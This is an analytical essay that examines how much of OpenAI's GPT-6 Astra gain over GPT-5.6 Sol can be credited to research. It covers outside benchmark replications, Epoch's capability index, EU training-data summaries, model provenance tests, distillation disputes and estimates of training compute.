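Outside results closely match some of OpenAI's figures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI reports a gain of 20.6 points, and Artificial Analysis measured 19.2. The test has only 66 tasks, so if they are a random sample of such work, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 6 points. A 19-point gain is unlikely to be an accident of which tasks the test includes, but a gain of a point or two would be very weak evidence of improvement.

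Small gains are also the ones that failed to replicate. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 1.4 points higher than Sol on DeepSWE, but Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored 4 points lower, at 68% against 72%. Different harnesses or settings could explain the disagreement. The safest conclusion is that the two models perform about equally well on that test.

Scoring rules can change the size of a reported gain even when testers agree on how well the new model performs. On AutomationBench, OpenAI reports a gain of 23.3 points. On the Artificial Analysis version, Astra leads Sol by about 9 points, 69% to 60%. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit, so Sol earns points for workflows it left unfinished. When Artificial Analysis counted only workflows that met every objective without breaking a rule, Astra scored 41.6%, almost exactly the 41.4% that OpenAI reported.

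Outside testers can also run tests that a developer leaves out. Artificial Analysis adapted its GDPval-AA test from OpenAI's own collection of tasks from 44 occupations. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below Sol on it. Elo ratings are based on head-to-head comparisons, and a 45-point difference means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early. OpenAI's table doesn't include GDPval, and every capability result it gives for both models favours Astra. This doesn't prove that OpenAI picked tests for their results, but a reader who saw only its table would think that Astra had no weaknesses compared with Sol.

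Outside testers sometimes have ties to the developer. Artificial Analysis evaluated Sol before its release in support of OpenAI. It also uses AI models to judge some of its tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists Sol as one of three models that compare pieces of office work, using a panel to reduce the risk that a judge favours its own family. These are reasons to look at more than one tester, but an outsider's result is still worth more than the developer's because the outsider has less to gain from a high score.

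The scores developers report for competitors' models need even more care. The English edition of OpenAI's launch post lists a FrontierMath Tier 4 score of 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while the Lithuanian edition lists 90.2%. The figures for Astra and Sol are the same in both.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A weighted average like the Intelligence Index can only compare models scored on the same tests, so scores from before and after a revision aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score and doesn't need every model to have been tested on all of them. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which is a little like using the results of students who sat more than one exam to convert marks between exams.

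Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. The slope α determines how quickly the expected score rises with capability. A statistical fit finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores at once. Two models' values of C can be compared even if the models took no test in common, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take.

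Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

The same formula shows how saturation shrinks the score gain from a given improvement in capability. Suppose a model's ECI rises from 162 to 166. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulty, the expected score rises from 97.0% to 98.7%, a gain of less than 2 points. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 164, it rises from 40% to 60%, a gain of 20 points.

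Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The scores draw on 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs 13 of these itself, takes 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for 14, mostly older ones. Using sources that publish results regardless of the outcome limits the effect of cherry-picking. The current list doesn't include ARC-AGI-3 or Terminal-Bench Science, so Astra's large gains on those tests don't directly affect its score.

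The ECI shares some problems with the benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across all effort settings, so the index does not hold the thinking budget fixed. Developers can also train for those benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's scores were 166 for Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Epoch AI found that the best score among all models had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Astra's 4-point gain over Sol would take three and a half months. OpenAI achieved it in eight weeks, although Sol was slightly behind the leading model when it came out.

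The uncertainty is about as large as the gain. In a table that Epoch AI compiled before it added Astra, Sol scored 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. Some of the uncertainty comes from the difficulty of the benchmarks, which affects both models alike and partly cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the width of the interval doesn't mean that the two models might well be equal. But the ECI alone can't distinguish a gain of 3 points from one of 5.

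Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, which help to show whether a gain is broad. They use the same scale as the overall score, so a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160. A model needs results between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in a subject to get a subject score. Saturation is a problem here too, because Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 is above that range, so a mathematics score for Astra has to come from other tests.

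By 11 November, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, was giving Astra's score as 169. The most likely explanation for the rise is a change of method. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 4 November report on switching the ECI to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for every capability and difficulty. Routine updates may also have contributed, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together and new results can shift a model's score even if its own data stay the same. Sol's score had already moved from 161.1 to 162 by the September comparison. New test results for Astra may have played a part too, and it is unclear how much each of these mattered.

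Whatever the reason, a comparison should not mix scores from the two dates. Subtracting Sol's September score from Astra's November score gives a gain of 7 points, but much of the extra 3 points is probably an artefact of the new method.

The choice of Sol as the older model matters more than any of these adjustments. Sol may already incorporate much of the research that OpenAI credits for Astra, in which case an eight-week comparison misses most of what "years of research" produced. GPT-5, from August 2025, is 16 points below Astra's September score. At the field's trend of 14 points a year, the expected gain over those 13 months is about 15 points, so by this measure Astra is roughly on trend from GPT-5.

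The best single estimate of the improvement over the eight weeks between Sol and Astra is 4 ECI points, with large gains in command-line work and little or none in some other areas. These results show that there was an improvement, but not what caused it.

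## Tracing what the new model was built from

Some of Astra's advantage over Sol may come from Sol itself. If OpenAI had trained Sol's weights further, Astra would have started with everything Sol had already learned. If OpenAI had trained new weights partly on Sol's outputs, Astra would have inherited only some of it. Outsiders can read the developer's disclosures and run provenance tests, which are statistical tests of whether one model derives from another. For Astra, the disclosures are much more useful than the tests.

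### What OpenAI disclosed

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to do the same for models already on the market. They fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which is meant to provide a "common minimal baseline" of information.

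The training-data summaries required by the EU AI Act set a low baseline for disclosure. As Maynard explains in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, the developer ticks one of three size bands for each kind of data, then answers yes or no to a list of possible sources. It doesn't have to state how much data came from each source, and nobody audits the answers. Outsiders therefore still have to take the developer's word, although regulators can now fine a company for an inadequate summary.

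OpenAI dated its summary for Astra 2 September 2026, the day before it put the model on the EU market. These are the main entries, in order:

| Entry | OpenAI's answer | What it adds about lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Model dependencies | Not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model | Astra's weights are new |
| Amount of data | Top band for text, images, audio and video | Nothing |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), no version given, and unnamed others | Recent web pages include text that AI models wrote |
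| Commercial licences | "Other", rather than yes or no | Nothing |
| Private data from third parties | Yes, unnamed | Could include other models' outputs |
| Crawled data | Yes, from about March 2013 to May 2026 | Same as for public datasets |
| User data | None from Astra itself, but some from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Conversations contain earlier models' answers |
| Synthetic data | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and from unnamed internal and third-party models | Earlier models' outputs went into Astra |
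| Other sources | Data that OpenAI, its vendors and hired professionals created | Nothing directly |

The entry on model dependencies is the clearest. Brockman would not tell Stratechery whether Astra was a new pre-train, but his company nearly answers that question in this entry. A fine-tune is an existing model trained further, so a model that is not a fine-tune or any other modification should have its own weights. Google used the same wording for Gemma 4, so it may be a stock answer, but it is still a factual statement in a legally required document.

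The base model underneath GPT-5.5 might not count as "a prior model" if OpenAI never released it on its own, so new post-training on that base might not count as a fine-tune. This reading is strained, and it is much more likely that Astra has new weights. If so, Astra doesn't contain the weights of Spud, the base that Brockman described in April, though the research behind Spud could still have gone into Astra.

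The synthetic data entry shows that outputs passed between generations. But OpenAI introduces its list of models with "including", so the list may be incomplete. GPT-5.6 is a family with at least three members (Sol, Luna and Terra), and OpenAI doesn't say which of them generated the data. The summary therefore doesn't establish that Astra learned from Sol in particular, though Sol is an obvious candidate.

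OpenAI doesn't say how much of the data earlier models wrote. Astra's text data exceeds 10 trillion tokens, and readers can't tell from the summary whether the share is a thousandth or a half. OpenAI describes the purpose only in general terms, saying that its internal and third-party models fill gaps where specialised data is scarce and may generate examples for uses such as reasoning, coding and safety. It doesn't explain how it generated or selected the examples.

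The method matters because a new model can learn more from an older one than the older one can reliably do. Suppose the older model has a 10% chance of solving a certain kind of problem on each attempt. If it tries each problem 30 times and a program checks the answers, about 96% of the problems will have at least one correct solution. A new model trained on those solutions could become far more reliable than the older one. The credit would belong partly to the older model, partly to whoever designed the checking program and partly to the computing power used for 30 attempts per problem.

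Some inheritance may also be unplanned. ChatGPT conversations contain answers from whichever model was running at the time, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it removes those answers before training. Web pages from 2025 and 2026 contain text from many companies' models. Counting this kind of inheritance, nearly every new model has some lineage from nearly every popular older one, so the mere existence of a link is uninteresting.

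The summary also has at least one entry that is hard to take literally. OpenAI gives March 2013 as the approximate start of its data crawling, but the company did not exist until December 2015. It may be counting pages that someone else collected. This casts little doubt on the statement about fine-tuning, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of any entry.

### How many summaries exist, and how good they are

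The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) came out on 7 August, five days after enforcement began. The typical grade was C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. AIAL criticized vague language, including about synthetic data, and had trouble finding many of the documents. OpenAI kept its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

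AIAL keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, which had grown considerably by early December:

| | 7 August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries found | 39 | 80 |
| Summaries graded | 38 | 64 |
| Models apparently missing a summary | 20 | 46 |

In August, AIAL could find a summary for only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi and Huawei as companies that had recently released models without one. DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance now appear on the list of filers. The 46 missing summaries include 14 for Google models, six for Anthropic models and four for OpenAI models. Companies have released more models and AIAL has had longer to look, so the rise from 20 to 46 doesn't show that compliance has got worse. The count of 46 is also incomplete, since Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, appears on neither list.

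OpenAI published a summary for Luna but, as far as AIAL can tell, not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the most important gap here. AIAL notes that Sol might not need its own summary if Luna were its base model, but doesn't know whether it is. Without a summary for Sol, outsiders can't compare Astra's summary with its predecessor's or check whether Sol is itself a fine-tune of an older model. A summary for Sol would not help much with quantities, though. Maynard points out that SmolLM3, an open model with just 3 billion parameters, falls into the same text band as GPT-5.5.

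AIAL gives Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Those grades reflect how well the summary serves people with legal interests in the data, such as copyright owners who want to know whether OpenAI used their websites. The summary is more useful for tracing lineage than the D+ suggests, because two of its entries are directly relevant and one of them gives a definite answer.

### How a provenance test works

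A test of the models themselves would not depend on the developer's word. The simplest kind relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a fine-tuned model tends to continue a piece of text in the same way as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a procedure that needs only the models' outputs:

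1. Choose random prompts that have no obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless because nearly every model will continue with "be".
2. Give each prompt to the suspect and to the supposed parent, and count how often they choose the same next token.
3. Do the same with the suspect and several control models, which are similar in purpose to the supposed parent but can't be ancestors of the suspect.
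4. Calculate how likely the excess agreement with the supposed parent would be if it were only luck.

The controls are essential because unrelated models often agree. All of them have learned the same languages, mostly from the same web.

Here is an invented example. A startup says that it trained its model from scratch, and a rival suspects that it fine-tuned the rival's model instead. On 1,000 prompts, the startup's model agrees with the rival's 62% of the time. It agrees with the closest of ten controls 51% of the time. The average of the two rates is 56.5%, and a standard test for comparing two proportions gives

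z = (0.62 − 0.51) / √(2 × 0.565 × 0.435 / 1,000) ≈ 0.11 / 0.0222 ≈ 4.96

The gap is about five times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If the startup's model were really no closer to the rival's than to the control, a gap at least this large would turn up about once in three million tries (p ≈ 3.5 × 10^−7).

The tester has to make this comparison with all ten controls, and each comparison adds to the chance of a false alarm. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the standard Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence as the number of controls grows. With ten controls and the usual 5% limit on false alarms, the strictest threshold is 0.05/10 = 0.005. Even the comparison with the closest control, which gives the weakest evidence, has a p-value far below that, so the tester concludes that the startup's model derives from the rival's.

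The one-in-three-million figure rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but it is not the probability that the startup is innocent, because both companies may have trained on similar data. Raw agreement of 62% is not strong evidence against the startup either, since the most similar pair of pre-trained models in Nikolić and colleagues' collection agreed on 64% of random prompts.

Adding prompts doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. Suppose the closest control had agreed with the suspect on 60% of prompts instead of 51%. With 1,000 prompts, the 2-point gap would not be significant (p ≈ 0.18). With 10,000 prompts, the same gap would be highly significant (p ≈ 0.002), even though copying explains it no better than before. Nikolić and colleagues found that as they added prompts, the test caught more of the real derivations but also flagged more models that merely resembled each other.

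They tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it named were correct (its precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parents (its recall). These results depend on good controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% in a collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in a more varied one.

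### Tests that avoid some of these problems

Shared training data is the most serious source of error in tracing a model's origins. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that two independent models with similar data can behave more alike than a parent and its real descendant. The paper's test instead uses the order of the parent's training data. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and fine-tuning doesn't erase the difference. If a suspected descendant systematically assigns higher probability to the parent's late examples than to its early ones, it must carry a trace of that particular training run. A model trained on the same data in a different random order would not show this pattern.

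The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes unmistakable over enough text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tunes of the open model families Pythia and OLMo, and got p-values of at most 10^−8 for all but six. They also caught an error, possibly an honest one, in the documentation of a commonly used research model. The developers of pythia-2.8b-deduped say they trained it on a dataset without duplicates, but the test strongly suggests that they used the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60).

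Next-token tests are also unreliable for chatbots, because the operator may wrap each prompt in a hidden template, which changes the first token of the reply even if the underlying model is the same. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) avoid this problem by asking multiple-choice questions and comparing the chosen options instead of the wording. They select questions that the supposed parent model confidently gets wrong, whatever the order of the options, and on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. If the tested model shares many of these unusual errors, that suggests it was built from the parent. In one example with 40 such questions, a fine-tuned version of the parent matched its answer on 39, and an unrelated model matched it on 10.

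Zhang and colleagues compared 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. At a threshold that would falsely flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs, while the next-token test of Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4%. This comparison somewhat understates the older test's performance, which was much better when every model received raw text without a chat template. With raw text, the older test was slightly better than Stemma at ranking related pairs above unrelated ones, but it still detected fewer related pairs at the 1% threshold.

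Even a 1% false alarm rate can be too high when real cases are rare. If someone screened 1,000 pairs of which 10 were related, Stemma should find about nine of them and raise about ten false alarms, so a flagged pair would be slightly more likely to be unrelated than related. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on a score alone.

Often there isn't a single suspected parent. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) start with a pool of candidates and test whether any is unusually close to the model being traced. If so, they add the closest one to a set of probable ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until the remaining candidates look equally distant. With enough prompts, the set should contain every true ancestor in the pool at least 95% of the time. In tests on models with two true ancestors among 50 candidates,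 it did so in 96% of cases, and the average set had only 2.1 members. The models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the standard setup used 100,000 prompts. The method can't identify an ancestor outside the pool, which is a serious limitation when developers have many unreleased models.

None of these measures of output similarity can show which model came first, either, because if A resembles B, B resembles A. Release dates often settle the order. Where they don't, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers it from the models' fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a task makes a model assign higher probability to examples of that task, and the model's descendants inherit the change. If B fits everything that A fits plus one more task, A is probably the parent. Over 25 small family trees, the paper's main method picked the right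 parent 74% of the time with the actual fine-tuning examples and 56% with only similar ones, compared with 12–17% for guessing.

### Why these tests say little about Astra

| Test | Needed from the supposed parent | Needed from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Next token for each prompt, and the same from good controls | Next token for each prompt |
| Order of training data (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Its training examples, in order | Probabilities for those examples, or enough replies to estimate them |
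| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Numerical scores for each possible answer | Answers to multiple-choice questions |
| Provenance sets (Qiu and colleagues) | Outputs from every candidate on many prompts | Outputs on the same prompts |
| Lineage trees (Ogawa and colleagues) | Probabilities for chosen text from every model in the tree, the original model's identity and a list of fine-tuning tasks | The same |

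Astra and Sol are both closed models, which makes it hard for an outsider to test whether Astra derives from Sol. Companies usually provide such models as a service that returns finished text. The model has often processed hidden instructions and produced hidden reasoning before its first visible word, so that word is a poor substitute for its raw next-token prediction. Few outsiders can get probabilities for text they choose, and none has the order of OpenAI's training data. OpenAI has everything these tests require, but it already knows whether Astra derives from Sol.

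OpenAI could allow an outside check without publishing its whole dataset. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer disclose the order in which a model trained on one harmless part of its data, such as the Wikipedia articles. If OpenAI did that for Sol and gave a tester enough access to Astra, the tester could look for traces of Sol's training run in Astra. A clear trace would contradict OpenAI's summary. Finding none would support it, although the researchers have shown only that the test works on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and frontier models are generally much larger.

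A simple similarity test would be hard to interpret even with full access. Astra and Sol come from the same company and probably share a great deal of training data, and GPT-5.6 generated some of the data used to train Astra. The two models would very likely look related whether or not Astra had inherited any weights. Stemma wouldn't settle whether it had, because Zhang and colleagues count distilled models as related to the models they learned from.

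### A dispute over weights

Outsiders can check much more when both models have open weights, but they can still get it wrong. On 1 January 2026, according to Digital Today, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of a Korean AI startup, alleged on the code-sharing site GitHub that Solar Open 100B, a model from his rival Upstage, was a derivative. He suspected that it came from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). The stakes were high because a national project to develop independent Korean models was about to publish its first evaluation results.

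The technical argument centred on LayerNorm weights, a small set of numbers that control the scale of signals inside a network. These weights are easy to misread because they are often positive numbers of similar size, and any two lists of such numbers look alike on some measures. For example, the invented lists (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, on a common measure where identical lists score 1. But their correlation, which compares how the numbers vary around each list's average, is −0.5, which is no sign of copying.

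Upstage replied that it had trained the model from scratch, and it held a public session to let people verify this (Park, 2026). In response to a complaint about licensing, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Kim, said the company had reused some open-source code to make the model easier to run, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution. Sharing such code does not count as lineage, because it carries over neither weights nor outputs.

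*solar vs glm*, the accuser's repository, reached a much weaker conclusion than the accusation: LayerNorm weights alone can't decide whether one model derives from another. GLM and INTELLECT, a model derived from it, had a correlation of about 1.0, compared with about 0.02 for Phi, an independent model. But the analysis still recommended methods that examine much more of the network, and without such a test, little evidence remained for the accusation. Even a striking similarity between two models means little until someone has checked how often it appears in unrelated pairs.

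### Distillation as a rival explanation

A model can also benefit from another company's model without sharing any weights with it. If a developer trains on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, some of the gain comes from the research and computing power behind the stronger model. Distillation is therefore a rival explanation whenever a developer credits a gain to its own research.

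The most prominent recent dispute concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in mid-July 2026. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that the US government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that several researchers objected, saying there was no public evidence for the claim. A Moonshot employee joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record, noting that Fable 5 had become public only on 1 July, about two weeks before K3.

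The timing is good evidence against the claim that K3 depended mainly on Fable 5, since pre-training alone takes weeks or months. It doesn't rule out a short round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers just before release, or the use of earlier Claude models. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed to Moonshot more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude, aimed at skills such as coding and tool use. With similar accusations against DeepSeek and MiniMax included, the alleged total was roughly 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

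Anthropic's evidence is more specific than Kratsios's statement. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic says it used details of the requests to trace accounts to individual researchers. But only Anthropic has those records, so outsiders can't check them. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations outright. The ministry also argues that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

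Even if Anthropic is entirely right about the 3.4 million exchanges, their number doesn't measure how much K3 gained from them. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion, less than a thousandth of a pre-training set of 10 trillion. The effect may still be significant, because a small amount of well-chosen data can matter a great deal in post-training. To measure the effect, Moonshot would have to train the model again without the data.

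On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). A month later, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained newer models on Astra's outputs. If those allegations are true, how quickly the two companies catch up with Astra is weaker evidence that they could have done so without OpenAI's research.

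*In the Wild West of AI, Everybody Is Accusing Everybody Else* (Wright, 2026) reported that JoyIn, a Chinese robotics startup, had accused OpenAI of distilling its systems and copying the design of JoyIn's website for Astra's launch. Wright's outlet had not verified the report, and a complaint about web design is not evidence about training. OpenAI's summary can't settle the matter, because in it OpenAI acknowledges synthetic data from third-party models but doesn't name them. OpenAI could easily have had permission to use those models.

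Distillation from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 is unlikely to explain Astra's gain by itself, because Astra is better than all three. It could explain more of the gain if OpenAI kept only the older models' best answers, or if one of the unnamed internal models was stronger than anything OpenAI had released. In the second case, OpenAI would still deserve the credit, but some of the research and computing power would have gone into a model the public has never seen.

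None of this shows how much research contributed. OpenAI could have trained new weights for Astra using the same recipe as Sol and a larger budget, with almost no new research. It could also have spent years improving reinforcement learning and applied the results to Sol's existing weights, which would make Astra a fine-tune that owed most of its gain to research.

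## Estimating how much computing power went into each model

If Astra's training run was much larger than Sol's, the extra compute could explain most of the gain, so an outsider has to estimate both models' training compute before crediting research. In the toy example, the new model was worth 20 times the old one's compute and the compute budget had grown fivefold, which gave the recipe 46% of the credit. The recipe's share would have been 63% if the budget had grown only threefold, and 23% if it had grown tenfold.

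### Two ways to count the operations

The first method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, running the network takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the same as Epoch AI's figure.

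The formula counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them per token, so using the total would overstate its compute 18-fold. The formula underestimates compute for a "looped" model, which passes each token through the same layers more than once. Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, called Astra "lightly looped" on launch day. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's parameter count, so outsiders can't use this method for Astra anyway.

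The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second, so 95 days at full speed would come to 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a utilisation of 33%.

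Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's database, explains that Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has enough information to use either, because utilisation is usually assumed.

### Astra's training run

OpenAI disclosed one of the four hardware inputs. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs" (the chips used to train AI models). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports that OpenAI called it the company's largest training run ever and said it took place at the Stargate site in Texas. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified the hardware as "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72".

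PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) took Huang to mean 100,000 server racks, which at 72 GPUs per rack would be 7.2 million GPUs. That can't be right, because 100,000 racks would need nearly 20 gigawatts of power, based on the calculation in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* that ten gigawatts would support about 51,000 such racks. The computing equipment at the Texas site was running on about 0.4 gigawatts over the summer of 2026.

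The other three inputs are assumptions. A Grace Blackwell GPU has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training. With 35% utilisation and a run of 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the calculation is

100,000 × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP

These values are ordinary. In its ten-gigawatt example, Epoch AI used 30% and about 100 days for a run on the same kind of chip. But each value could easily be wrong, and so could the assumption about precision. The same chips do about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for much of their training.

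| Precision | Utilisation | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 30% | 60 | 3.9 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 90 | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit | 40% | 120 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit | 35% | 90 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 8-bit | 40% | 120 | 2.1 × 10^27 |

The highest estimate is about five times the lowest. Every row uses exactly 100,000 chips, but OpenAI said "more than 100,000", so the true figure could be higher still.

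The site's construction limits how much higher the figure could be. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements to date each building. The first two, with room for about 100,000 of these chips, were running by late December 2025. The next two probably started around 23 May 2026 and doubled the site's capacity. Oracle, which owns the chips, didn't announce the delivery of two more buildings until a week after Astra's launch. If OpenAI had used every working chip on the site from late December until launch day, at 35% utilisation, the total would have been 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 5.4 × 10^27 in 8-bit. Unless OpenAI also used chips somewhere else, the real run must have been a good deal smaller, because it had to finish early enough to test the model before launch.

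Training duration is the input with the least evidence. *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks OpenAI's models, dates the start of training to around January 2026 and the end of pre-training to around July, but gives no sources for those dates. Six months on 100,000 chips would mean about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. Artificial Analysis lists Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026. OpenAI more likely added recent data partway through the run than started it after April, since a start that late would have left only about four months for pre-training, post-training and safety testing.

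Epoch AI's own estimate for Astra is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to a post by Our World in Data on 2 December 2026. That is the highest figure in the database and 38% above the central estimate here. Either 34 more days of training or a utilisation of 48% would explain the difference.

Epoch AI labels its estimates "confident" (within a factor of 3, with 90% probability), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 31). It reserves "confident" for cases where reliable sources give specific technical details, such as both the number of chips and the number of training days. By that standard Astra probably belongs in the "likely" group, which would put its training compute between 9.4 × 10^25 and 9.4 × 10^27. The construction dates rule out the top of that range if all the training took place in Texas.

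### The missing figure for Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have no published compute estimate. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable also have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading models.

If Astra was OpenAI's largest run ever, as the company's statements indicate, it used more computing power than Sol. Assuming Astra used 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the ratio between them is about 2 if Sol used 5 × 10^26 and about 9 if Sol used 10^26. Errors in utilisation would affect this ratio less than either figure alone, because utilisation was probably similar in the two runs and would largely cancel. The numbers of chips and days would not cancel, and nobody outside OpenAI knows either for Sol.

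One way to estimate Sol's training compute is to work backwards from its test scores, as Epoch AI has done for some older models. Epoch took models with known training compute, fitted a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and used the curves to find the compute that would predict the new model's scores. On models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

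That is respectable accuracy, but the method can't be used to decide how much credit research deserves, because it assumes that the new model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. If Sol scored well because OpenAI's research had made training more efficient, the method would overestimate the computing power used for training, and the research would get no credit.

Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 differ widely by method. Epoch AI's estimate from benchmark scores was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. In separate work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that implies 1.1 × 10^26 to 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 2 to 8 times the benchmark estimate. Either the hardware figures are too high or GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than the curve relating compute to benchmark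 scores predicts, a shortfall that the benchmark estimate alone would not reveal.

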